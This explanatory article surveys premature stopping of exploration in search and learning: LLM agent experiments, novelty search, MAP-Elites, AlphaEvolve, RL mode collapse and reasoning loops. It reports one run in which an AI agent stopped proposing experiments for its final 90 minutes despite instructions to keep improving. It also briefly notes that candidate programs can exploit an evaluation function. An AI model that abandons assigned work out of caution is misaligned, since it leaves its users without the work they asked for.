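In experiments, language model agents have stopped exploring well before they should according to the theorems. In *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 30 models designed drones by assigning defense values to seven components, such as the engine and the antenna. Each model could test up to ten designs on a total of 200 drones before submitting a final one. It could inspect only the drones that came back, so the evidence it saw could be misleading. In one group of scenarios, a working antenna revealed drones to the enemy, so the best design protected the antenna very little.

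The best model's final designs survived 68 percent of the time, while the best possible designs would have survived 78 to 85 percent of the time. In 74.4 percent of 504 antenna sessions, the agent tried at most two values for at least one component. Chen and colleagues call this "component lock-in" and treat it as a failure.

That figure overstates the problem, however, because the measure would also count a careful experimenter who changed one component at a time as locked in. Trying three values for each of seven components that way would take 15 designs, and the agents could test only ten.

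Other results are better evidence that agents stopped too soon or ignored what they had found. In 12.5 percent of the sessions, the agent lowered the antenna's protection but stopped before reaching the best range. In another 9.7 percent, it tested a value in that range but then submitted a much higher one. In one of these sessions, Claude Opus 4.5 found a design with 70 percent survival but then abandoned the design's low antenna setting.

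Bad luck may explain some of these choices. An agent that divided its drones evenly would test each design on 20, so its measured survival rate for a design with a true rate of 70 percent would typically be off by about 10 percentage points. A good design could therefore look bad, just as a good arm can fail on its first try. Many agents also found a better design when Chen and colleagues started them with one that was better than any similar design but not the best overall.

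*INFERENCEBENCH* (2026) gave agents more freedom. Each agent had two hours and one powerful graphics processor to make a language model answer requests as fast as possible, with instructions to keep improving until time ran out. The agents knew many ways to do this. In 96 percent of runs, for example, the agent mentioned storing the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. But in nearly 94 percent of the 180 runs, the final system used the same software package, vLLM, and in the median run the agent tried only one set of nonstandard settings for it.

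In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had a working system after 28 minutes. It tried two small changes, hit an out-of-memory error during a restart, and then proposed no new experiments in about the last 90 minutes. It kept checking that the system was ready and explained that further changes might break it.

That fear was partly justified, because a system that didn't work at the end counted as no improvement, and several agents ruined good systems with late changes. If each run had been scored on its best valid system instead of its final one, Claude Opus 4.6's average speedup would have risen from 3.89 to 7.77 times the baseline. But an agent could have reduced this risk by saving its working settings before trying others.

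More exploration would have led to larger speedups. A program that tried vLLM settings at random for two hours reached a speedup of 10.20, and a more systematic search program reached 11.53. The best agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 8.08. Extra time didn't help much. Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly worse with eight hours than with two.

A different set of instructions helped Claude Opus 4.7 far more. The new prompt told agents to measure a baseline, change one thing per experiment, record each result and save the last 15 minutes for final checks. It didn't say which settings to try or change the objective. Claude Opus 4.7's average speedup rose from 2.25 to 8.61, largely because 11 of its 12 runs now ended with a valid system, compared with 5 before. GPT-5.4 improved only from 5.08 to 5.51. For Claude Opus 4.7, at least, much of the problem was how it ran experiments, and better instructions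 fixed that without changing its goal.

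## Searches that stall because the objective misleads them

In a bandit problem, an agent can abandon the better option after an unlucky result. A search can stall even without bad luck if its score gets worse along the only route to the goal. Researchers call such a score deceptive.

### A dead end next to the exit

In a hypothetical maze, a robot's score at the end of a run is 100 minus its distance from the exit in meters. The robot starts 60 meters away, so it scores 40 if it stays put. A corridor leads straight toward the exit but ends at a wall 10 meters short of it, where the score is 90. The only open route leads away from the exit to a bend 80 meters from it, where the score is 20, and then around to the exit, where the score is 100.

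A search that keeps making small changes to its best robot soon produces one that drives to the wall. If a changed version turns back and gets as far as the bend, it scores 20 and the search discards it. The search is then stuck, because only a version that got almost all the way around would beat 90, and a small change is unlikely to get that far in one step. Unlike the points in CoastRunners, this score ranks the right outcome highest, and it is misleading only about which failed attempts are worth building on.

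In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) compare a search misled by its objective to a finger trap, a woven tube that grips a finger at each end. Pulling the fingers apart tightens the tube, and the way to get free is to push them together first.

*Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) notes that the maze is a metaphor for search, not a path-planning problem. A robot with a map could plan the detour, but this robot can't see the whole maze, and the search is for a way of steering that gets it through.

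### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley used an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates, selects some as parents and makes altered copies of them. Their candidates were small neural networks that steered a simulated robot. The robot had six distance sensors and a rough compass that pointed to the exit. In the ordinary version, the algorithm favored robots that ended up close to the exit. Novelty search kept the same algorithm and settings but favored robots that did something new. It works as follows:

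1. Describe each robot's behavior with a few numbers. In the maze, these were the coordinates of the place where the robot ended up.
2. Compare that behavior with those of the current population and of an archive of earlier robots. The robot's novelty is its average distance from its k nearest neighbors, ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ), where μᵢ is the i-th nearest.
3. Add the robot to the archive if its novelty is above a threshold.
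4. Favor the most novel robots as parents, and repeat until one reaches the exit.

Suppose k is 3 and the distances are squared, as they were in the maze experiments. A robot that stops at the wall, 1 meter from each of three earlier robots, has a novelty of 1. A robot that stops at the bend, with its nearest neighbors 10, 10 and 20 meters away, has a novelty of (100 + 100 + 400)/3 = 200. Novelty search therefore favors the second robot, although the ordinary algorithm would favor the first. As more robots reach the bend, novelty there falls and the search begins to favor robots that stop elsewhere.

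The archive records where the search has been. Without it, the population could leave a corner of the maze and the search could later count that corner as new. But the record doesn't have to be complete. Novelty search still solved the hard maze in all 40 runs when Lehman and Stanley limited the archive to the 250 latest entries.

They tested three selection rules in two mazes, with 40 runs each and up to 250,000 robots per run. The table shows how many runs found a robot that reached the exit:

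| Selection rule | Medium maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the exit | 40 | 3 |
| Random | 21 | 4 |
| Novelty | 40 | 39 |

(The paper later gives 4 instead of 3 for closeness in the hard maze.) In the hard maze, selecting for closeness was no better than selecting at random. In the medium maze it always worked, but took about 56,000 attempts on average, compared with 18,000 for novelty search. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) later tested a series of harder mazes, and selecting for closeness failed in all 100 runs of the most deceptive one.

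The ordinary algorithm already protected one kind of variety by reducing competition between networks with different structures. This didn't get it out of the dead end, because networks with different structures can all drive to the same wall.

Novelty search also did better at making a two-legged robot walk. Rewarding distance favors robots that fall as far forward as possible, whereas novelty search soon runs out of new ways to fall. Over 50 runs, its best walkers covered 4.04 meters on average in 15 seconds, compared with 2.88 meters for robots selected for distance. The single best walker covered 13.7 meters, about twice as far as the best robot selected for distance.

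### The case against ambitious objectives

Lehman and Stanley conclude from these results that "to achieve your highest goals, you must be willing to abandon them." They argue that the more ambitious a goal is, the less the steps that lead to it resemble it, so a search that compares everything with the goal will throw those steps away. Their companion paper, *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011), suggests that searching for a fixed objective may limit what evolutionary computation, and even machine learning as a whole, can achieve.

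In slides for a workshop on innovation, Stanley describes a picture of a skull that people bred by repeatedly choosing images that interested them. When a program instead selected images for their resemblance to a target, the results were still terrible after 30,000 generations. He says a better measure of resemblance would make things worse, because the images that led to the skull don't look like a skull. Stanley and Lehman extend the argument to culture in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, with the example that jazz and blues led to rock and roll although nobody in the early twentieth century was trying to invent it.

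These examples support a weaker claim than the general thesis. People found the skull image without aiming for it, and an image found so indirectly is likely to be hard for a program to reach by aiming directly at it. The example also doesn't show that people who follow their interests will find any particular picture someone has asked for. Nobody set out to create rock and roll, so its history can't show how people fare when they pursue a goal.

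The maze experiment is better evidence because both methods had the same target. Novelty search still partly used the goal there, since it checked whether each robot had reached the exit and stopped when one had. But it didn't use closeness to the exit to choose parents.

### What novelty search needs from its designer

Novelty search works less well when it is easy to do something new without learning anything useful. Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, so robots could drive off into empty space, where any slightly different direction led to a new place. Novelty search solved this maze in only 5 of 100 runs, and selecting for closeness to the goal solved it in 2.

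The number of possible behaviors was only part of the problem. In another test in the enclosed maze, Lehman and Stanley described each run by 200 of the robot's positions instead of just the last one. This made the space of behaviors vastly larger, but novelty search still solved the maze consistently and about as fast. The walls still limited where a robot could go, so it had to learn to steer around them to reach new places.

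Novelty search also requires someone to decide what counts as different. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the exit, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. The search treated a robot at the wall and a robot in a distant passage as the same if they were equally far from the exit. A coarse but sensible description, which divided the maze into only 16 squares, worked much better. The search took about three times as long as before but was still far more reliable than selection for closeness.

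Recording the robots' end positions also uses some knowledge of the goal, which is to end up in a certain place. A designer who recorded their average speed instead would have had less reason to expect success.

Novelty search isn't designed to improve a solution once it finds one. Lehman and Stanley suggest using it to find a rough solution and then using the objective to refine it. They also describe how Jean-Baptiste Mouret repeated the maze experiment, rewarding both novelty and closeness to the goal. Searches that rewarded only novelty found solutions fastest, but those that rewarded both found more exact ones.

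Another approach uses only the objective but splits it into parts. A robot's total score in the maze can be the sum of its progress at each time step. *Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) breaks such totals into many partial scores and selects on those, to solve deceptive problems without explicitly rewarding variety.

### Keeping the score and adding an archive

MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, still scores candidates but compares scores only among those that behave similarly. It divides the possible behaviors into cells and keeps the highest-scoring candidate found in each.

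Suppose each cell in the maze is a region of the floor. The robot at the wall, which scores 90, competes only with others that stop near the wall. The robot at the bend scores only 20 but keeps its own cell, so the search can still use it as a parent. A modified copy of it that gets a little further fills the next cell, and this continues around to the exit.

*GAE* (2026) describes a common measure of such an archive, the sum of the scores in all filled cells. If the robots at the start, the wall and the bend score 40, 90 and 20, the total is 150. A robot that gets past the bend and scores 30 fills a new cell and raises the total to 180, although 30 is far below the best score. The total never falls, because the archive replaces a candidate only with a better one.

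Go-Explore, a method from 2019, applies a similar idea to video games such as *Montezuma's Revenge*. It keeps an archive of situations the player has reached, returns to one of them and explores from there. A promising situation therefore remains available when later attempts fail.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that combines an archive with language models to improve computer programs. A user supplies a starting program and a function that scores candidates. AlphaEvolve draws a parent and several other programs from its database and shows them to a language model, which proposes a change. It then runs the changed program, scores it and adds it to the database. The database uses a method inspired by MAP-Elites and by "islands", separate populations that evolve mostly on their own.

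The evaluation function stays the same, but the programs can change a great deal. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dated from 1969. The program that found it had gone through 15 successive changes, some of which added random noise to help it explore. On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction about 75 percent of the time and beat it about 20 percent of the time. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports further new constructions, and Google DeepMind (2026) describes the system's use in critical parts of Google's infrastructure.

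However, an archive can't correct a score that rewards the wrong thing. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar system in which a second agent reviews new programs and rejects any that exploit the evaluation function.

### What happens without the archive

AlphaEvolve's success doesn't show that its archive was necessary. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) notes that Google DeepMind published few details of AlphaEvolve's program database, so outside researchers have mostly studied open-source systems modeled on it, such as OpenEvolve. These researchers disagree about how much the archive helps. *RankEvolve* (2026) warns that a search that always modifies its best program would quickly stagnate. *CodeEvolve* (2025) tested its system with and without a MAP-Elites archive and found the archive "clearly necessary" for beating AlphaEvolve's results.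 Exchanging programs between islands also helped, but too much exchange made the programs more alike and could do harm.

A much larger study found no such need. In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) started with a greedy search that always asks a language model to improve the best program so far, and added OpenEvolve's features in stages. They tested 30 setups with four models on three mathematical problems, giving each setup the same number of attempts as the greedy search. The models made more than 3.1 million attempts in total.

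No setup was significantly better than greedy search across the 12 combinations of model and problem. The most promising setup picked a random earlier program 20 percent of the time and the best program otherwise. In repeated comparisons, it beat greedy search on most combinations 91 percent of the time. A setup exactly as good as greedy search would do so about 39 percent of the time. The 91 percent result looked significant on its own, but not after correcting for the number of setups tested. The full OpenEvolve setup beat greedy search on most combinations only 3 percent of the time.

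The larger study deserves more weight, since Gupta and colleagues ran each setup five times and list *CodeEvolve* among the studies that relied on three runs. But it doesn't show that variety is useless:

- In one test, they enlarged the archive from the single best program to several of the best. This didn't help, but the highest-scoring programs may all be close relatives. It's like keeping five robots at the wall instead of one.
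- They added MAP-Elites together with another feature, which shows the model extra programs as inspiration, so the test doesn't isolate the archive's effect.
- OpenEvolve can sort programs by features such as their length. Programs of different lengths may still work in the same way, just as differently built networks can drive to the same wall.

A language model can also rewrite much of a program in one step, so it may get past a dip in the score that would stop a search limited to small changes. The scores in these problems were usually a good guide. Halfway through, the ranking of runs by score correlated strongly with their final ranking in 11 of the 12 combinations. In a very deceptive problem, an early lead would predict the final ranking much less well.

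Gupta and colleagues used this to narrow down 12 runs with various setups. They kept the best five a quarter of the way through, the best two at the halfway point and the best one after three quarters. This took as much computation as five full runs. The average score rose from 84.4 percent with greedy search to 85.8 percent.

One of the three problems is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Diversifying the search on this problem raised the score of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, from 24.5 to 35.1 percent, but lowered that of Qwen3-4B from 56.1 to 52.4 percent. Since both models had the same objective, whether a score misleads a search depends partly on the changes the searcher can make.

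### Stalling where the score is a perfect guide

Language models can also stall on problems with no dead ends. In *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) asked three models to minimize mathematical functions. In each of 200 rounds, a model received its earlier guesses with their results and proposed eight new guesses. Zhang and colleagues called a run stagnant if it closed less than 20 percent of the gap between the best initial guess and the true optimum.

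By this measure, 22 of the 180 runs were stagnant: 16 of 60 for Qwen3.5, 5 for GPT-5-mini and 1 for DeepSeek-V4. None of the runs with classical optimizers were. The simplest function, Sphere, is just the squared distance from a hidden point, so every step closer improves the result. The table shows how much of the gap each method closed on average when it had to find ten numbers at once:

| Method | Share of gap closed on Sphere |
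|---|---|
| CMA-ES, a classical optimizer | 100% |
| Random guessing | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 63% |
| GPT-5-mini | 20% |
| Qwen3.5 | 15% |

Qwen3.5 stalled in four of five runs even when it had only two numbers to find. The objective was not deceptive, and CMA-ES solved it with the same number of guesses, so the objective can't be the cause. Zhang and colleagues attribute the stalling to a tendency to make cautious changes near known points. They had turned off extended reasoning or set it to a minimum, so the results show only how well the models guess numbers directly, without first working out a method.

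The same models did well when Zhang and colleagues had them control the step size of a simple classical optimizer by choosing from a fixed set of options. On four other functions, all three models closed about half of the gap on average, compared with 42 percent for a constant step size. When Qwen3.5 instead had to write the step size as a number, its choices stayed within a narrow range.

### When the goal itself keeps an agent at the wall

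The search in the maze stalls because the score is its only guide. An agent that wants to reach the exit, and knows that closeness can mislead it, has a reason to visit new places. Novelty is then an instrumental goal, which the agent can drop once it sees a way out. A fixed terminal goal therefore doesn't by itself make a search stall, although an agent that can't tell which steps will prove useful may still need a very long time.

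The goal is to blame only if the agent values closeness itself, at every moment, and is too impatient to make the detour. Suppose its reward at each step is its current score. Staying at the wall then earns 90 per step. Suppose the detour takes 20 steps that earn 50 each, after which the agent earns 100 per step at the exit. With a discount factor γ, the detour is better only if

50(1 − γ²⁰) + 100γ²⁰ > 90,

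which requires γ to be above about 0.989. At γ = 0.95, even an agent with a perfect map of the maze would settle at the wall.

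## Loss of variety during training

Reinforcement learning often makes a language model produce fewer kinds of candidates, which limits what a search can build on. A model that could solve a problem in several ways before training may use only one afterward, even though the rule for awarding reward never changed. Sometimes this narrowing increases reward, but in other cases the learning method narrows the model further than maximizing reward requires.

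### How one of two equal solutions can win

Suppose a problem has two correct solutions, A and B, which both earn a reward of 1, and a model initially produces each half the time. Under a simple learning rule, each time the model produces one of them, training multiplies that solution's odds against the other by 1.5. If the model produces A first, the odds become 1.5 to 1, so it has a 60 percent chance of producing A next. B can still catch up, but every A makes another A more likely. Once A has come up ten more times than B, its probability is about 98 percent. The model always ends up producing one solution almost every time, and in about 74 percent of training runs it is the one that came up first.

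The model earns a reward of 1 per attempt throughout training, so the reward neither encourages nor discourages narrowing. Whether the model narrows depends on chance and the learning rule.

Common methods for language models are less crude. GRPO samples a group of answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all the answers are correct, it changes nothing. Narrowing can still occur when some answers are wrong, as Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show for an idealized learner. The logarithm of the odds between A and B changes at the rate

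p(A)·a(A) − p(B)·a(B),

where p is an answer's probability and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the average reward. Suppose the model gives A 40 percent of the time, B 30 percent and a wrong answer 30 percent. The average reward is 0.7, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.3. The rate is 0.12 − 0.09 = 0.03, and A pulls ahead although B is just as good.

Sinha and colleagues describe the resulting growth as exponential, but with equal rewards it is far slower, because the advantages shrink as wrong answers disappear. In this example, wrong answers have fallen to about 3 percent when A is twice as likely as B, and to about one in 3,000 when A is nine times as likely. When A and B are exactly equally likely, the growth rate is zero, so chance variation in the samples has to start the process.

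The proposed remedy divides each reward by the fraction of samples in the group that have the same outcome. If six of eight samples are A and two are B, and both outcomes have a reward of 1, A's reward becomes 1.33 and B's becomes 4. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, ordinary GRPO ended up in one region, while the new version found all four. The remedy also changes the objective, because training now settles on probabilities proportional to reward. An outcome worth 0.5 keeps a third of the probability when the only alternative is worth 1, whereas an agent that maximized the original reward would never choose it.

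*Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* proposes a different update rule, which reinforces an action only to the extent that its reward differs from the program's prediction for that action. Once the program correctly predicts a reward of 1 for both A and B, choosing A again changes nothing. The rule leaves the rewards unchanged, but the finished policy may not maximize them, since an action that earns 10 can keep some probability even when another earns 100.

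### The best policy under a penalty for change

Designers often penalize a model for moving away from a reference model, usually a copy of itself from before the training. The objective is then the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

where π(y) is the probability of answer y, π_ref(y) is its probability under the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't help, so R(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) must be the same for every answer. This gives

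π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β).

According to *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, training with a KL penalty can be understood as updating beliefs, starting from the reference model. Maximizing reward without the penalty, according to the same paper, leads to collapse.

Small differences in reward can have huge effects. If the reference model finds two answers equally likely and one earns 0.1 more, the optimal odds between them are:

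| β | Odds in favor of the better answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 22,000 to 1 |
| 0.001 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ to 1 |

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) describe 0.001 as a commonly used value of β, the weight of the penalty, in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They argue that loss of variety is therefore often the correct solution to the problem designers have set, so no amount of exploration or computing power would prevent it. A weak penalty can still be useful. In one of their examples, the better of two answers earns a reward of 1 and the worse earns 0.75, but the reference model produces the worse one almost seven times as often. The optimal policy produces the better answer more often only if β is below about 0.13.

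Their argument is weaker when correct answers earn equal rewards. The exponential factors then cancel, so the optimum keeps the same odds between two correct answers as the reference model, whatever β is. If the model gave one correct answer 15 times as often as another before training, it should still do so afterward.

Real training can narrow a model's answers more than this optimum does. GX-Chen and colleagues rewarded a small language model for giving either 1 or 2 in the right format. Across a range of penalties, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one answer. Most, but not all, settled on 1, which was more likely at the start. The formula can't explain why a run would drop the more likely of two equally good answers, so the learning process must have caused at least part of the narrowing.

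They fixed the problem by adding a small bonus to good answers that are rare in the reference model. With β at 0.01, a bonus of about 0.027 offsets odds of 15 to 1. Many runs then gave 1 and 2 about equally often. Like dividing the reward by frequency, this changes the objective.

An entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its choices evenly, has the same effect as a KL penalty with a reference model that gives every answer the same probability. With a bonus weight of 0.1 and two answers with rewards of 1 and 0.9, the best policy picks the worse answer 27 percent of the time and gets an average reward of 0.973 instead of 1. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalized optimum gives every answer some probability if the reference model does, and concludes that the policy can't collapse. But that probability could be one in 22,000, and the model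 would then hardly ever give the answer.

### Entropy and the limits of performance

Policy entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads probability over its possible choices. For language models, researchers average it over tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model produces one at a time. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on math and coding problems. They used no entropy bonus and no penalty for diverging from the reference model. On average, 73 percent of the fall in entropy and 76 percent of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps.

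Accuracy R and entropy H followed the curve

R = −a·exp(H) + b,

where a and b depend on the model and its training data. When entropy reaches zero, accuracy reaches a ceiling of b − a. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point.

The fit alone doesn't show that lost entropy stops a model from improving. A model that has learned all it can from its training problems would also have low entropy, and two quantities that both level off will often fit a simple curve. Cui and colleagues note that other models and training data have shown different patterns.

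They also explain that entropy falls when the choices a model already favors tend to receive higher rewards, as is usual for a competent model. Suppose a model chooses one token 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent, which is an entropy of 0.47 bits. Reinforcing the common token until it reaches 95 percent lowers the entropy to 0.29 bits, while reinforcing the rare one until it reaches 20 percent raises it to 0.72 bits. The drop in entropy was greatest on easy problems and came mostly from a tiny share of tokens.

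The standard remedies did poorly. A small entropy bonus had little effect, a large one made entropy grow out of control, and a medium one kept entropy steady but did no better than other methods. A penalty for moving away from the reference model also kept entropy steady but lowered accuracy.

Three other remedies leave the reward alone and change how the model learns from it. One concerns clipping, a rule that limits how far a single round of updates can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20 percent, a token with a probability of 80 percent can rise to 96 percent, but one at 1 percent can rise only to 1.2 percent, so the limit mostly holds back rare tokens. "Clip-higher" raises the upper limit to 28 percent. Clip-Cov ignores a random few of the tokens that do most to lower entropy. KL-Cov holds such tokens close to their probabilities at the start of the round. The table shows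 average accuracy on seven math benchmarks:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| With clip-higher | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| With Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| With KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

These gains suggest more strongly than the fitted curve does that losing variety had held the models back. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) isolates the effect of clipping by making rewards random. No answer is then better than another, yet the lower clipping limit still raises entropy and the upper limit lowers it, so this kind of narrowing can't come from the goal.

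Higher entropy doesn't always improve performance. Cui and colleagues held entropy at different levels and found no relationship between the level and how well the model did. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), one method drove entropy almost to zero early in training, but its 7-billion-parameter model still solved 71 percent of the problems in a standard math test. A model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8 percent to 0.2 percent within 400 steps. Its answers grew until they hit the length limit, and almost none contained a final result in the required format. Nearly every attempt failed, so training had almost no successes to reinforce, and the model never recovered. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account, also reports that Clip-Cov slows some collapses without preventing them, and that low entropy was sometimes a sign of useful specialization.

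### Does long training widen or narrow what a model can solve?

Researchers often measure the range of problems a model can solve by letting it try each one many times. Pass@1 is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and Pass@256 is the chance that at least one of 256 does. Training can raise Pass@1 while lowering Pass@256. For example, training might raise a model's success rate on one problem from 50 to 90 percent and lower it on another from 1 to 0.1 percent. Average Pass@1 would then rise from about 26 to 45 percent, while average Pass@256 would fall from about 96 to 61 percent.

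*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in a 7-billion-parameter math model trained for 20 rounds on the same problems. Between the 5th and 20th rounds, Pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while Pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

During training, the model learned to solve some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. Pass@256 still fell because the model stopped solving a larger number that the original had solved. Training used eight attempts per problem, and a model that succeeds in one of eight will almost certainly succeed in at least one of 256. Further training on such a problem can't raise Pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied. When Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had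 failed, Pass@256 rose above that of the original model on difficult benchmarks.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, used a small image classifier to study why results differ so much between experiments. They first trained it on handwritten digits, some far more common than others, and then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. Reinforcement learning on the common digits narrowed the range of digits it could recognize. Training on the rare digits widened that range at first, but after long training the classifier began to forget the common ones. The range did not narrow in a network that started reinforcement learning from random weights.

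They found a similar trade-off in language models. Training on hard problems raised average scores only modestly, but it did more than training on easier problems to expand the range a model could solve. Long training on hard problems also made the model worse at easy ones. This may explain why long training has helped models solve a wider range of unfamiliar puzzles, where they have little to forget, but has narrowed the range of problems they can solve in mathematics, which they already know well.

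Other 2026 results suggest that the choice of problems matters. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds losses on problems the original model rarely solves, where a small sample of answers may contain no correct one to reinforce. Its remedy protects the original model's range of answers on those problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) instead uses a teacher to give the model a little guidance on problems just beyond its reach, so that some attempts succeed. This extended the range of problems the model could solve, and training still rewarded correct answers.

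When a model's chance of solving a problem drops from 1 to 0.1 percent, its expected reward falls slightly. A model that kept its rare solutions while improving elsewhere would score higher, so one that loses them is stuck to that extent.

### The echo trap

Agents that act over several turns can lose so much variety that their rewards fall. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on three simple tasks: choosing between two slot machines, pushing boxes in the puzzle game Sokoban, and crossing a slippery frozen lake. A larger model learned to shop on a simulated website. Each round of training used eight starting situations, with 16 attempts at each.

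On the slot machine task, the models at first reasoned in varied ways about what the machines' names might mean and how much each machine might pay. Later they repeated the same phrases, and performance eventually collapsed. Wang and colleagues call this the "echo trap," in which training reinforces a line of reasoning that happened to earn reward, and the model then produces more of that reasoning to train on. The shopping model, which did well from the start, kept improving.

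Warning signs appeared before average reward collapsed. In one of the frozen lake runs, by step 40 the attempts at each situation had begun to earn nearly the same reward, and the collapse came at step 90. By then the updates to the network had become so erratic that recovery was unlikely.

Training only on the situations where the rewards varied most between attempts delayed or prevented the collapse. On the frozen lake, keeping the most varied 75 percent of situations delayed it from step 100 to step 140, and keeping 50 percent prevented it. The collapse lowered the agents' reward, so they were stuck, and the filter helped without changing what they were rewarded for. The models also received a small entropy bonus throughout training, but it wasn't enough on its own to prevent the collapse.

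An entropy bonus can also contribute to a different kind of collapse. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) describes models whose reasoning looks varied but doesn't depend on the problem. For example, a model might face eight equally common problems and answer each with one of four stock paragraphs, chosen at random. Its entropy on any one problem is 2 bits, but the paragraph gives no information about which problem the model was solving. If the model instead had one fitting paragraph for each problem, its entropy on any one problem would be zero, but the paragraph would give all 3 bits of information needed to identify the problem.

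Across Wang and colleagues' training runs, success had a correlation of 0.39 with a measure of how well the reasoning identified the problem, and between −0.11 and −0.14 with entropy. They attribute the loss of variety to situations where every attempt earns about the same reward. These attempts teach the model little about the task, but the entropy bonus and the penalty for diverging from the reference model keep changing it in the same way regardless of the problem.

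Filtering out those situations raised the best success rate of a 3-billion-parameter model from 12.9 to 28.9 percent in Sokoban and from 67.0 to 77.9 percent on the frozen lake. It helped less elsewhere and lowered some scores. The benefit disappeared when the ice became so slippery that differences in reward were mostly due to luck.

### Networks that lose the ability to learn

A policy that has narrowed may still be able to learn something new, but some networks lose that ability after long training. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues published the best-known demonstration in *Nature* in 2024. In an earlier version, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), a network learned to tell two kinds of pictures apart, then another two, and so on through thousands of pairs. Its accuracy was about 89 percent on early pairs but only 77 percent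 on the 2,000th, although the later pairs were no harder.

One cause is a common kind of unit in these networks that outputs zero whenever its input is negative. While it outputs zero, training can't adjust the weights that feed it, so if its input becomes negative for every example, the unit is stuck at zero. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that two standard game-playing programs lost the ability to learn as their tasks changed. Replacing such units with a version that also passes on negative inputs reduced the problem. According to *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024), deep networks whose units just add up their inputs don't lose this ability, but they can represent only simple relationships.

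Dohare and colleagues' remedy is to reset a small fraction of the least-used units during training. In 2022, Evgenii Nikishin and colleagues had helped reinforcement learning agents by periodically resetting part of the network while keeping the agent's stored experience. Both methods change the network without changing the objective it is trained on.

Adopting a new goal would not restore a network's ability to learn, called its plasticity. Loss of plasticity shows up when the task changes, so an agent that had lost it would have trouble learning to pursue the new goal.

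## Repetition in language-model agents

In the echo trap that RAGEN describes, a model becomes repetitive during training because it learns from its own repetitive reasoning. A language model can also fall into a loop after training. Its weights no longer change then, so whether it loops on a given attempt must depend on something other than its goals, such as how it selects words or how much of its history is in its context.

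### Loops in written reasoning

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and some get stuck repeating one sentence until they reach their output limit. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens on 60 problems from the AIME, an American high school math contest. A response counted as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times.

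The rate depends on the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token. At temperature 0 the model always picks the likeliest token, which researchers call greedy decoding. Every reasoning model in the study looped under greedy decoding:

| Model | Responses that looped |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
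| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |

The OpenThinker3 models learned by imitating the written reasoning of QwQ-32B. QwQ-32B loops in 4 percent of its responses, and a student that copied it perfectly would do the same, but the smaller student looped in 30 percent. Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause of the looping.

Most models also looped more on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51 percent of its responses to the hardest third of the problems and 13 percent of those to the easiest third. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning was an exception. It often found the answer and then wrote over and over that it would give the answer in plain text. It looped more on easy problems because it reached that point more often on them.

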